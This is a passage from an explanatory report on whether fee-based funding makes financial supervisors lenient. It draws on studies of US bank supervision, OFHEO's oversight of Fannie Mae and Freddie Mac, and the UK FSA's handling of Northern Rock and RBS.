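The most important evidence against blaming the fees comes from the FDIC. WaMu paid it insurance premiums that it could not have escaped by moving to another federal charter, yet the FDIC did not challenge WaMu's rating of 2 in any year up to 2007. It reasoned much as the OTS's examiners did, that the risks had not yet shown up as losses. Other supervisors behaved similarly. The hearing record includes testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that supervisors of several large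 financial firms had found weaknesses before the crisis but held back from forceful action because the firms looked financially strong and their managers had promised improvements.

So even supervisors who did not depend on WaMu's fees were too lenient before 2008. The fees may do more to explain why the OTS resisted for months after losses appeared and the FDIC changed its mind. But that resistance has another explanation. William Isaac, a former FDIC chairman, observed that the OTS wanted to keep WaMu in business, while the FDIC, as insurer, wanted to resolve its problems before they became more expensive. The fees probably reinforced leniency that had other causes, but the records of WaMu's supervision do not show by how much.

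### What Congress changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS. In July 2011 the OCC took over federal thrifts, the FDIC took over state-chartered ones, and the Federal Reserve took over thrifts' parent companies. The OCC's *Office of Thrift Supervision Integration; Dodd-Frank Act Implementation* (2011) wrote the OCC's part of the transfer into the agency's rules. Congress kept the levies, which federal thrifts now paid to the OCC, but ended the competition between two federal supervisors funded by levies. The OCC would still supervise a bank that made Countrywide's move today.

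Banks can still move between federal and state charters, but Section 612 of the Act restricts this for troubled banks in both directions, as the OCC and other supervisors explained in a 2012 joint statement. A bank generally cannot convert while it is under a formal enforcement order or a memorandum of understanding about a significant supervisory matter, or if a state attorney general has taken final enforcement action against it. There are exceptions, but the bank's current supervisor can block them by objecting to the conversion or to the plan for fixing the problems, according to Adler's *Regulators Release New Details on Charter Conversions*.

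The exceptions are still disputed. In May 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, opposed one for United Texas Bank, a state bank that wanted a national charter while under an enforcement action over its money laundering controls. He argued that exceptions should be rare and that the bank had not made a compelling case (Barr, 2026, *Statement on Conversion of United Texas Bank by Governor Michael S. Barr*).

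Section 612 changes a supervisor's incentives only after it has acted. An order now makes it harder for a bank to leave, so the supervisor risks less income by issuing one. But a bank that expects trouble can still switch when examiners have criticized it but not yet issued an order. The OTS took no enforcement action against WaMu from 2003 to 2006, so section 612 would not have stopped WaMu from moving to a state charter in those years, despite more than 370 findings against it.

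## Studies of whether fees make bank supervisors lenient

The records of Washington Mutual's supervision cannot show how much its fees mattered, because nobody knows how the same officials would have acted without them. Economists have studied data on thousands of banks to look for an answer. Their main difficulty is that American banks choose their supervisors. If banks under one supervisor get better ratings than banks under another, the first supervisor may be more lenient, or sounder banks may have chosen it.

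### Two supervisors for the same bank

State-chartered banks offer a way around this problem. A state banking department and a federal agency supervise each one together. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve for banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System and the FDIC for the rest. The Riegle Act of 1994 aimed to spare these banks state and federal examinations in the same year. Under the rules that followed, the two supervisors take turns examining each bank, every 12 months for larger banks and every 18 months for smaller ones.

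States fund bank supervision through levies that rise with a bank's assets. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC have other income and charge nothing for these examinations. The same bank therefore alternates between a supervisor that charges it and one that doesn't.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used confidential records from 1996 to 2010 to compare the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same banks. A fixed timetable determined which supervisor examined a bank, which supports a causal reading because a bank couldn't arrange to face the state in a bad year. Some banks will have deteriorated just before a federal examination and others just before a state one, but these differences should cancel out over 15 years and thousands of banks.

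Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades and state supervisors 38%. The federal share was 69% for downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State supervisors made 55% of the upgrades, so they partly reversed the federal decisions. The gap was widest in the management rating, where examiners have the most discretion.

Most examinations left the rating unchanged, so the average difference was small. A bank's rating worsened by about 0.07 points at its first federal examination and improved by about 0.05 at the next state examination. Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits under federal supervisors. Some banks began adjusting their accounts two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, so the measured differences between supervisors were probably smaller than the real ones.

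State supervisors disputed the findings when an early draft appeared. *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012), a press article reposted on Sumit Agarwal's website, quotes several objections. California's banking commissioner, Bill Haraf, thought the study was biased because two of its four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve System. He also pointed out that a bank's condition can change between examinations. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, replied that such changes would not keep going in one direction for 15 years. Esther George, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, said that state and federal supervisors talk to each other continually. But this contact should have narrowed the gap between the two groups.

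A more serious limit is that only banks with a rating of 1 or 2 take part in the rotation, and most are small. At the start of the study, the average bank had $160 million in assets if its federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve and $95 million if it was the FDIC. The results may not hold for a bank the size of Washington Mutual.

### Were the state ratings too mild?

A gap between two supervisors' ratings does not by itself show which of them is right, but Agarwal and colleagues found some evidence that federal examiners were not too harsh. Banks whose federal ratings were unusually severe compared with their state ratings were about 40% more likely to get into serious trouble. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures. The researchers acknowledge that these patterns are correlations, and that a healthy economy may need some banks to take risks and fail.

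Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used the same rotation to get closer to a causal answer. Some banks happened to face the stricter federal examiners early in the 2008 financial crisis. Supervisors soon ran short of staff and concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled, so the banks that had faced federal examiners early stayed under close scrutiny.

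Strict supervision raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, a large effect when only 3.4% of banks in the main sample failed. Supervisors also closed these banks about a year sooner, and the failures cost the insurance fund about 9% less relative to the banks' assets. This suggests that milder supervisors had left open some banks that should have closed. But the strictly supervised banks also lent less, even to businesses, whose loans had defaulted less often than other loans.

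### Why state supervisors were more lenient

The rotation isolates the effect of changing supervisors but does not explain it. A state banking department differs from the FDIC in how it raises money, its staff, its political superiors and how much it stands to lose when a bank fails. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked at which circumstances widened the gap between state and federal ratings.

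The table shows how much the gap widened with a one-standard-deviation change in each circumstance, roughly the difference between an average case and a fairly unusual one.

| Circumstance | Increase in state leniency relative to federal supervisors |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment in the state | About 50% |
| Larger bank | About 30% |
| Fewer state examiners moving to jobs in finance | About 25% |
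| Slower growth in local house prices | About 20% |
| Less state spending on training examiners | About 10% |

Local economic conditions had the largest effect. A downgrade can lead to a bank's closure or its sale to a bank from another state, and state supervisors have more reason than federal ones to worry about the lost jobs and lending. They were therefore most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is also when banks were most likely to be in trouble.

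States with better-trained and more experienced examiners were stricter. But the researchers found no systematic link between leniency and either a department's budget relative to the assets it supervised or its number of examiners per bank. A levy may therefore do little to make a supervisor stricter unless it pays for more skilled examiners.

The researchers found no evidence that self-interest made state supervisors lenient. Leniency was unrelated to how often a state's officials were convicted of corruption or how well the state ranked for integrity. Examiners also did not appear to be going easy on banks in the hope of a job, since those in lenient states were less likely to move into finance. The researchers treated such moves as a sign of skill, so the lower rate also supports the resources explanation.

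However, none of these measures shows how much a department depends on fees. The researchers did not know what each bank paid, so they used its size as a stand-in. State supervisors were more lenient towards larger banks, which pay more. But larger banks also employ more people, are harder to understand, and can more easily afford to switch charters, which would give a supervisor reason to fear losing them. The result is consistent with the fee explanation but does not distinguish it from the others.

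It is also unclear how much of the fees the departments could keep. Agarwal and colleagues note that fees may go into a state's general fund, but even then a department might want a large industry to justify its budget. Supervisors were more lenient in states where the legislature had a say in the department's funding, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

The researchers' conclusions changed over time. The abstract of an early version of *Inconsistent Regulators* listed industry capture among the explanations for differences between states. In 2012, Seru conceded that they had no conclusive evidence that examiners were protecting their budgets. When the Quarterly Journal of Economics published the paper in 2014, local conditions were the best-supported explanation. The abstract reported no support for self-interest and reported that resources mattered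 only "to some extent".

### Elections and personal connections

*Independent Regulators and Financial Stability* also points to local politics. It examines a change in the early twentieth century that put previously independent state bank regulators under governors' control. Afterwards, fewer of the banks these regulators supervised failed during campaigns for governor. The pattern did not appear among national banks or during campaigns for other offices. Delaying bank failures also reduced business bankruptcies during the campaigns, which helps explain why a governor would want the delays.

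*Political Incentives for Regulatory Forbearance*, a dissertation from the University of California, San Diego, covers state banking agencies led by political appointees. State-chartered banks under these agencies paid more to raise money than national banks in the same state, which suggests that investors trusted the state supervisors less. The difference grew before elections for governor, and the state-chartered banks were disproportionately likely to fail just after those elections.

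Personal connections can also make supervisors lenient, however they are funded. Nearly one in three US banks has a director who used to work for a bank regulator or has advised one. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2023), in *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies*, found that these banks faced weaker discipline and shifted more of their risk onto the public safety net. They argue that the connections are more likely to bias supervisors than to lead to an exchange of favours. Supervisors can therefore be lenient without expecting anything in return, and tests for corruption or career ambition would miss this leniency.

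### Attempts to isolate the fees

Many other things change with a bank's size, so size is an imperfect proxy for the fees it pays. A fee schedule can help separate the effect of fees from the other effects of size. The OCC's marginal rate, for example, drops at fixed size thresholds, while a bank's workforce and complexity should grow smoothly across them. If a supervisor's treatment of banks changes abruptly at those thresholds, fees are the likely reason.

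Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, used the fee schedule to study how fees affect supervision. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, cite a later version as evidence that banks respond to leniency by putting off corrective action until their extra risks turn into losses. This finding concerns how banks behave under lenient supervision and does not measure how much more lenient a given fee makes supervisors.

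The paper appears never to have been published in a journal. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* cites a 2017 version as a working paper, and in August 2025 Manela's list of *Working papers* still had it under "Not so working papers", separate from his publications. Papers go unpublished for many reasons, so this does not show that the results are wrong, but the paper is a weak basis for policy.

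Thresholds in a fee schedule also involve small sums. If the half-yearly rate drops by 1 cent per $1,000 at some threshold, a bank that grows by $1 billion beyond it will pay about $20,000 a year less than it would have at the old rate. That amount is negligible for an agency the size of the OCC. Comparisons around thresholds are therefore poorly suited to measuring the fear of losing a large payer altogether, which was the main concern about the OTS.

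### Banks that change supervisors

Research on charter switching bears more directly on that fear. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Richard Rosen (2003, 2005) and Marcelo Rezende (2011) suggesting that banks seek softer supervisors by changing charters, merging or moving. Banks, even the largest, switch in both directions between state and national charters. Chase Manhattan took a state charter in 1995, and its successor, JPMorgan Chase, returned to a national one in 2004.

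A better rating after a bank switches charters is hard to interpret. It may mean that the new supervisor is lenient or is trying to attract more banks, but the bank may also have changed its managers or its business when it switched. And if banks tend to switch after an unusually bad examination, some of their ratings would have recovered anyway.

Agarwal and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding national banks, thrifts and banks that had switched charters to their sample. Comparing each bank with itself over time, they found about the same gap between state supervisors and the Federal Reserve or FDIC as before, but no significant difference between state supervisors and the OCC or OTS.

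Critics of levies would predict this pattern, since the OCC, the OTS and the states all charged levies and the stricter agencies did not. But the figures for the OCC and OTS depend on the unusual banks that switched. These banks did not switch on a set timetable, so other reasons for the change in ratings cannot be ruled out. The researchers declined to draw a conclusion from these figures.

They also found that more new banks opened in, or moved to, states with more lenient supervisors. This supports the idea that banks seek light supervision, but it does not show that states offered it to raise fee income. Small banks have other reasons to prefer state charters, including simpler applications and lower fees.

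When the OTS was abolished, federal thrifts moved to the OCC. They paid levies both before and after the move, so the existence of a levy can't explain any change in how strictly they were supervised. Granja and Leuz (2017), in *The Death of a Regulator*, studied how the move affected lending. According to Correia and colleagues, Granja and Leuz found that stricter supervision could lead institutions to correct weak management and lending practices, and so to lend more.

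### What happens when supervisors lose staff

The evidence that banks take more risk when supervisors lack staff is stronger, because it draws on an office move in September 1983. The Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, Arkansas, which supervised thrifts in five states, moved to Dallas for reasons unrelated to the thrifts' health. It offered its staff meagre relocation packages, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned.

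Only two of the remaining employees were field agents, and they split almost 500 thrifts between them. Later in the savings and loan crisis, a supervisor normally handled no more than three. Recruitment was slow, partly because the Reagan administration ordered staff cuts at the end of the year.

Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with thrifts elsewhere that followed the same rules. Thrifts in the district raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points. They also grew faster and used accounting devices to inflate their reported capital. More of them later failed. Their failures cost the insurance fund more because supervisors were slower to close insolvent thrifts and the thrifts held more bad assets.

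Similar commercial banks in the area, which had a different supervisor, showed no such pattern, so the local economy probably did not cause it. In 1986 the thrift regulator in Washington brought in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks. The 2017 version of Kandrac and Schlusche's paper reports that the additional risk-taking stopped once the outside staff arrived. The final version appeared in the Review of Financial Studies in 2021.

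The move nearly eliminated supervision for about two years, so we can't infer from the study what a 10% budget cut would do. The effect may also have been larger because Congress had recently allowed thrifts to make riskier investments. Still, the results are hard to explain unless supervisors had been restraining the thrifts.

These supervisors also worked for a regional bank that the thrifts owned, which is about as close a financial tie as a supervisor could have to its industry. Yet the thrifts took much more risk once the supervisors were gone. The comparison shows that supervisors with close financial ties to an industry can still limit its risk-taking, though it doesn't show whether more independent supervisors would have been stricter.

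The amount of supervision also matters in less extreme conditions. Supervisors spend extra hours on banks that rank among the largest in their region, so a bank can get more attention than a similar one with bigger neighbours. Beverly Hirtle and colleagues used this difference to study the effects of supervision. They report that the banks with more attention made safer loans and had less volatile results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

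Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend argue in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* that earlier research concentrated on supervisors' distorted incentives and paid too little attention to how much staff time supervisors have and how they divide it among banks. They point out that time has often run short when many banks were in trouble. This happens because troubled banks take up more of it. In Correia and colleagues' data, the frequency and length of examinations more than double as a bank approaches failure. A budget that is adequate in quiet years can therefore leave a supervisor short of examiners in a crisis.

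Banks' owners may also lose from weak supervision. In *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, Bisetti (2019) studied an unexpected reduction in the Federal Reserve's remote monitoring of small banks. The banks' stock market value fell by 7% relative to the book value of their equity. They also manipulated their reported earnings more and appear to have spent more on internal audits to replace the lost supervision.

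According to HKUST (2026), the Hong Kong university where Bisetti works, many in the industry believe that reporting to supervisors reduces shareholder value. Bisetti's results suggest shareholders can benefit from a supervisor who checks what managers tell them. Bank managers who lobby for a smaller levy or lighter supervision may not be acting in the interests of the owners who pay for it. But the study covers one kind of monitoring at small banks, and a higher share price does not necessarily mean a safer bank.

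### Separating fees from resources and politics

None of the published studies reviewed here compares supervisors that differ only in who pays them. State departments that charge fees are more lenient than federal agencies that don't, but the federal agencies are also further from local politics and often have better-trained staff. To isolate the effect of fees, researchers would need to know what each bank paid, how much of the money the department kept and what share of the fees came from the largest payers. They could then check whether the gap between state and federal ratings changed when a state changed how its department was funded.

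The case for adequate resources holds whether or not fees make supervisors lenient. After the Little Rock supervisors left, for reasons unrelated to the thrifts they oversaw, those thrifts took more risk. If a levy is the only realistic way to pay for enough skilled examiners, it could make supervision more effective even if it also caused some leniency. None of the studies measures both effects, so they can't show which would be larger.

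There is stronger evidence that local politics makes supervisors lenient than that fees do. Leniency rises with unemployment, and the timing of bank failures follows the electoral calendar. Funding a state department through an appropriation instead of a levy would not reduce its concern for local jobs, and could make it more dependent on politicians who share that concern.

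## The US regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which Congress created in 1992 and abolished in 2008, depended on both industry and politicians for its money. It supervised only two companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which paid its costs, but Congress decided each year how much the agency could charge them.

Congress chartered both companies to support home lending. They buy mortgages from lenders, who can then lend the money again. They keep some of these loans in their own portfolios, financed by borrowing, and bundle others into securities that they guarantee. The companies had private shareholders, but investors expected the government to rescue them in a crisis. Creditors therefore had little incentive to watch the companies' risks, as the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Richard Shelby, pointed out at a hearing in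 June 2006 (hearing record, *The OFHEO Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae*, 2009).

That left most of the work to OFHEO. Neither company could move to another supervisor, so OFHEO, unlike the Office of Thrift Supervision, did not have to fear that a company paying its fees would switch.

### A levy that needed a vote every year

Before 2008 the law let OFHEO's director charge the companies enough to cover the agency's reasonable costs, but only "to the extent provided in appropriation Acts", according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *§ 4516. Funding*. The money went into a Treasury fund, and OFHEO also needed an appropriation to spend it, according to the old statute as reproduced by Cornell University's LII. Each year OFHEO requested a sum, Congress set the amount, and OFHEO billed the companies in two instalments, splitting the total in proportion to their assets, including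 the mortgages they guaranteed for others. American Banker noted in the mid-1990s that few financial regulators needed yearly approval to spend money that came from industry.

This arrangement let the companies hold down OFHEO's budget while paying every bill in full. Each year, they could lobby a small group of appropriators to keep the next bill low. Agreeing to this saved taxpayers nothing, because the companies covered OFHEO's costs either way.

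Fannie Mae worked to keep OFHEO dependent on appropriations. OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006) describes the 1992 Act, which weakened the agency's powers and subjected it to appropriations, as a key political victory for the company's management. In January 2000 a Fannie Mae executive, William Maloni, sent the chief executive, Franklin Raines, a list of budget requests that included "keeping OFHEO in the appropriations process". OFHEO thought Fannie Mae wanted the agency to rely so heavily on the company's information and expertise that the company would in effect regulate itself. Fannie Mae also objected repeatedly when OFHEO hired outside consultants, arguing that they would see confidential information.

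### A small agency and two enormous companies

In the mid-1990s OFHEO had a budget of $15 million. Its director, Aida Alvarez, asked for another $857,000 to hire experienced analysts and examiners, and American Banker reported that members of Congress had balked. By 2004 the budget had grown to $39.9 million, according to the property news service Inman (2004).

The sums on the other side were much larger:

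| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| OFHEO's budget, mid-1990s | $15 million |
| OFHEO's budget, 2004 | $39.9 million |
| Outside inquiry that Fannie Mae's board commissioned in 2004 | About $70 million |
| Franklin Raines's pay, 1998 to 2003 | More than $90 million |
| Fannie Mae's expected costs for correcting its accounts, investigations and lawsuits, 2005 and 2006 | More than $1.3 billion |
| Fannie Mae's own mortgage portfolio, 2006 | $722 billion |
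| Both companies' portfolios, 2006 | $1.5 trillion |

When Fannie Mae had to correct its accounts, its new auditor alone put more than 300 people on site.

OFHEO's 2004 budget came to about $2.70 for every $100,000 in Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's portfolios. Washington Mutual paid the Office of Thrift Supervision nearly four times that rate. The comparison is rough, because Washington Mutual's fees also helped pay for supervising smaller thrifts, and two companies in one line of business may need fewer examiners for their size. But counting the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed without owning would make OFHEO's figure even lower.

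Fannie Mae can't have cared much about the fee itself, and the prospect of weaker supervision was a much stronger reason to want a smaller levy. In September 2004 the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, Michael Oxley, and its senior Democrat, Barney Frank, asked for OFHEO to receive $59.2 million the next year. Fannie Mae's share of the increase would have been about $10 million, a trivial sum for a company of its size.

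### How Fannie Mae used Congress against its examiners

In January 2003 Freddie Mac announced that it would have to correct its past accounts. The Government Accountability Office (2005) later told the Senate that OFHEO had not detected the irregularities early. In July OFHEO opened a special examination of Fannie Mae. It concluded that Fannie Mae had overstated its income and capital by an estimated $10.6 billion, and that executives had manipulated earnings to hit the targets that triggered their bonuses.

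Between 2002 and 2004, members of Congress four times asked the inspector general of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which housed OFHEO, to investigate the agency. Fannie Mae was involved in at least the last two requests.

The third investigation examined whether OFHEO had complied with a spending rule. Fannie Mae's lobbyists had helped congressional staff write the rule, a clause in the 2004 appropriations act that required OFHEO to spend at least 60% of its budget on examinations and safety and soundness. The rule left about $16 million for everything else, although it sounds like a way to strengthen supervision. An OFHEO spokeswoman told National Mortgage News that the Senate's version served no purpose and could harm the agency's work. The inspector general found that OFHEO had complied.

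The fourth request accused OFHEO of leaking confidential information from the special examination. OFHEO found a nearly identical draft of the request letter on Fannie Mae's computers, dated before Congress sent the real one. Duane Duncan, who ran the company's lobbying, confirmed under oath that Fannie Mae had instigated the request. He said senior executives hoped the inspector general's report would discredit the examination. The report wasn't public, so Fannie Mae campaigned for its release. When the report appeared on a congressional website for one hour, the company copied it and then circulated it to analysts and congressional staff.

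CFO (2006), a magazine for finance executives, reported that Senator Kit Bond twice requested investigations of OFHEO in 2004. Bond chaired the subcommittee that handled HUD's budget, so he also had a large influence on OFHEO's funding.

The most direct attack came in September 2004, around the time OFHEO published its first findings. Fannie Mae's lobbyists worked to insert a provision into the next appropriations bill that would withhold $10 million, a quarter of OFHEO's 2004 budget, until Armando Falcon, the director who had started the examination, was replaced. A Senate panel adopted the condition, but in the final negotiations Congress replaced it with a non-binding call to dismiss Falcon and his deputy.

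OFHEO was not a neutral source on these events, because Fannie Mae had tried to remove OFHEO's director. Companies are also entitled to lobby Congress, and calling this lobbying an unsafe and unsound practice was OFHEO's own judgement. But OFHEO based its account of what happened largely on Fannie Mae's own documents and Duncan's sworn testimony.

The campaign failed to stop the examination. In December 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission agreed with OFHEO that Fannie Mae had broken accounting rules, and Raines left. Falcon was still director the following spring. Appropriations also helped OFHEO, but only after it had publicly missed a major problem. After the Freddie Mac scandal, Congress approved an extra $4.5 million for the special investigations of both companies, according to National Mortgage News.

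### Fannie Mae's response

When OFHEO released its final report in May 2006, Fannie Mae (2006) announced a settlement with OFHEO and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It agreed to pay a $400 million penalty and to stop expanding its mortgage portfolio without OFHEO's approval, but neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. The company did not directly address the lobbying allegations in its statement. Daniel Mudd, Raines's successor, said the company had learned lessons about "hubris and humility".

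Mudd went further at the Senate hearing the following month, saying that the "arrogant, defiant" Fannie Mae had to end and that he had disbanded the division that oversaw the lobbyists. He also supported a "strong, well funded regulator" with the normal powers of a bank supervisor. Shelby replied that he had seen no evidence of this in the previous six months, but James Lockhart, then OFHEO's acting director, told senators that Fannie Mae's lobbyists had become much less active.

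Mudd had some ties to the old approach. In a 2003 email, he described asking a Treasury official to speak to the Securities and Exchange Commission if OFHEO was "not falling in line". Fannie Mae's chairman, Stephen Ashley, believed this concerned the company's plan to register its shares with the Commission.

### Was the problem money or legal powers?

The accounting scandals are the best evidence that OFHEO needed more money. It missed Freddie Mac's irregularities when its budget was small, and uncovered Fannie Mae's after Congress had paid for special investigations. But by then examiners also knew where to look, because Freddie Mac had admitted its irregularities. And Fannie Mae's auditor, KPMG, kept assuring the board that the company did not share Freddie Mac's problems, even though KPMG had far better access to the books than OFHEO did.

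OFHEO's funding explains less about what happened in 2008. That September the government took control of both companies as mortgage losses depleted their capital, and the Treasury eventually put in about $190 billion. OFHEO had known for years that the companies were badly run. Lockhart told the 2006 hearing that neither had adequate internal controls, risk management or accounting systems. When asked what OFHEO needed, he first named authority over capital and the power to put a failing company into receivership, and then more flexibility over OFHEO's own budget.

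The 1992 Act set the companies' minimum capital at 2.5% of the assets on their own books and 0.45% of the securities they guaranteed. OFHEO could not change those figures, however many examiners it hired. It also lacked authority over new products. The Congressional Research Service explained that HUD held the general regulatory powers over both companies, while OFHEO was responsible only for their financial soundness. In its performance report, OFHEO (2006) hoped that Congress would give it control over new products, the power to limit the companies' portfolios and independence from appropriations.

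OFHEO did have some power, and had used Fannie Mae's accounting failures as grounds to stop the company's portfolio from growing. But in early 2008, as other lenders pulled back, it lifted the limits on both companies' portfolios and relaxed an extra capital requirement so that they could buy more mortgages. It did so because Washington wanted the companies to support the housing market, not because it lacked examiners or legal authority, so a supervisor with more money might well have done the same.

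Weak powers therefore seem to explain more of the failure to restrain the two companies than weak funding does, but these causes are hard to separate because the same lobbying kept both the powers and the funding weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Improving the Effectiveness of GSE Oversight* describes bills in 2003 and 2004 that would have replaced OFHEO and freed its successor's assessments from annual appropriations, but none became law in that Congress. Fixing both problems might not have been enough. The Office of Thrift Supervision could close a thrift and had a levy that needed no yearly vote, and it still did not restrain Washington Mutual.

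### What Congress changed in 2008

In March 2008 the Government Accountability Office again urged Congress to create a single regulator, in Shear's testimony *Housing Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (2008). Congress did so at the end of July in the *Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008* (2008). The Act created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which took over OFHEO's work, some of HUD's powers and the supervision of the Federal Home Loan Banks, regional lenders that fund other lenders. It also gave the agency most of the powers OFHEO had wanted over capital, portfolios and receivership.

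Congress removed the reference to appropriation acts from the funding law. The director now decides how much the agency needs and charges it to the companies. Under the U.S. Code, the money is not considered public or appropriated, and the director does not need the White House budget office's consent to the agency's financial plans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still divide their share in proportion to their total assets. The Home Loan Banks pay separately for their own supervision, so neither group subsidises the other.

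The director can also charge a troubled company for the enforcement work it causes, and can bill it immediately if its ordinary payments fall short. FHFA's rules provide for a reserve to cover unexpected expenses. OFHEO, FHFA's predecessor, had to ask Congress for extra money when it investigated Fannie Mae, whereas FHFA could charge the company for such an investigation.

It is hard to know how well this would work against a hostile Fannie Mae, because FHFA has controlled its two largest payers, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, for nearly all of its existence. Just over five weeks after the Act became law, the agency put both companies into conservatorship, a form of government control that gave it the powers of their boards and shareholders. When Volkova (2026) reported in *Pulte's new intelligence role clouds FHFA agenda* on plans to sell shares in the companies to the public, a sale was still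 only a possibility.

### Independence from the White House

The 2008 Act gave FHFA a single director with a five-year term, whom the President could dismiss only for cause. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) the Supreme Court struck down that protection, so the President can now dismiss the director at will. President Biden replaced the director on the day of the ruling. Like the Comptroller of the Currency, FHFA's director can raise money without Congress but has little protection from the President.

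Bill Pulte, President Trump's choice as director, also became acting director of national intelligence in June 2026. Trump said the second appointment was temporary, according to National Mortgage News' *Trump says Pulte will only be temporary intelligence director* (2026). People in the mortgage industry told Volkova that it could delay the share sale. A director who also runs the intelligence services for the President is not independent of the White House in any ordinary sense, whatever the funding law provides.

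The director's control of the budget extends to the inspector general, who checks the agency's work. In the autumn of 2026, Pulte said that FHFA would slash its inspector general's budget, and Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee asked him to testify (Williams, 2026, *In oversight preview, Dems demand FHFA's Pulte testify*). Because FHFA has no yearly appropriation, companies can't attack it the way Fannie Mae did in 2004, but Congress also can't use an appropriation to protect the inspector general, as is the case with the OCC.

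## The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks until 2013, had the financial freedom that OFHEO wanted. It charged firms a levy and set its own budget without a yearly vote in Parliament. It also didn't have to compete with other regulators for fees, because the UK has no equivalent of American charter switching. Despite this secure funding, it supervised several large banks poorly before the 2008 crisis.

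### Northern Rock

Northern Rock became the UK's fifth-largest mortgage lender by relying on short-term loans from other banks instead of customers' deposits. When that lending dried up in August 2007, it had to ask the Bank of England for help. Depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008, according to US Embassy London's *UK Financial Services Authority Admits Failings Re Northern Rock* (2008), a diplomatic cable.

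About eighteen months before the rescue, an FSA panel had decided that Northern Rock deserved the lightest level of supervision. It lengthened the gap between the bank's major risk reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008).

The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, asked its internal auditors to review the supervision of Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007. They found that supervisors had held only eight regular meetings with the bank in that time, with none in 2005 and one in 2006. Five took place on a single day and two by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings, according to *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) in the Independent. Northern Rock was also the only firm in the FSA's "high impact" category without a programme of actions to reduce its risks.

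The staff supervising Northern Rock changed often, and there were too few of them. Repeated reorganisations put the bank under three FSA heads of department in less than three years. Until June 2006 it belonged to a department that mainly supervised insurers, and then to a team whose only other major firm was an insurance group. It joined the other deposit-taking banks only in February 2007. Supervisors didn't have to give the FSA's risk panels developed financial analysis, so, as Moore points out, the panels had no way to see how unusual the bank's funding was.

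The auditors listed inadequate resources among their four main criticisms. Two months earlier, the House of Commons Treasury Committee had also found that the FSA did not devote enough resources or time to supervising Northern Rock, according to Central Banking's *Lessons of Northern Rock*. But the FSA itself decided how many supervisors to employ and where to assign them, and it gave the largest banks far more attention.

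The FSA could also pay for more supervisors once it wanted them. After the audit, it set out to recruit 218 extra staff to supervise large firms. It had filled 38% of these posts by November 2008 and about 90% by June 2009, according to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009). Unlike OFHEO, the FSA needed only a decision by its own managers and board to hire them, although filling the posts took more than a year.

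More supervisors might not have saved Northern Rock. The FSA maintained that acceptable supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome. Its director of internal audit said the review supported the FSA's general risk-based approach, according to a press release reproduced in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*. Executives from several leading banks told American diplomats that the approach itself was at fault, because under it the FSA had not moved Northern Rock into a higher risk category as the bank's lending grew. They also thought Sants was using the audit to justify a bigger budget. Their banks would have to pay for that budget, so they had a reason to play down the shortage of staff, but later events supported their criticism of the approach.

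### Royal Bank of Scotland and the choice to supervise lightly

Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) failed in October 2008, and the government put £45.5 billion into it. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) report *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) found that, with one exception, the bank's supervisors had largely done what the FSA expected of them, but the FSA had expected too little.

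Supervisors relied on assurances from a bank's managers and control departments, and did little testing themselves. From 2006 the FSA also offered cooperative, well-run firms a "regulatory dividend" of less intensive supervision, which could include lower capital requirements. RBS received this dividend in 2006 and 2007. The reviewers concluded that the FSA had been rewarding firms for meeting what should have been the minimum standard.

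The FSA also kept its teams small on purpose. In May 2005 the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained in a speech that heavy-handed supervision was holding back business. The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, wrote to assure him that the FSA was proportionate, noting that only six people supervised HSBC. Black (2015) adds that McCarthy compared them with 30 full-time American supervisors based at Citi, a similar bank, and that none of the six worked on HSBC full-time. The RBS team was about the same size as HSBC's. By 2011 the FSA considered this level of staffing severely deficient.

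McCarthy presented a small team as an achievement. Gordon Brown, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, had promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch" in regulation. The law also required the FSA to consider the UK's competitive position. According to the reviewers, if FSA leaders had proposed tougher supervision before mid-2007, they would almost certainly have faced complaints that they were damaging London.

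The FSA was reporting on its own failure and had an interest in sharing the blame with politicians, but McCarthy's letter and the ministers' speeches date from before the crisis. The reviewers also blamed a worldwide belief that financial innovation had made banks safer, and the FSA's wide remit, which drew managers' attention towards the treatment of customers. They did not cite a shortage of levy income, or fear of losing it, as a cause.

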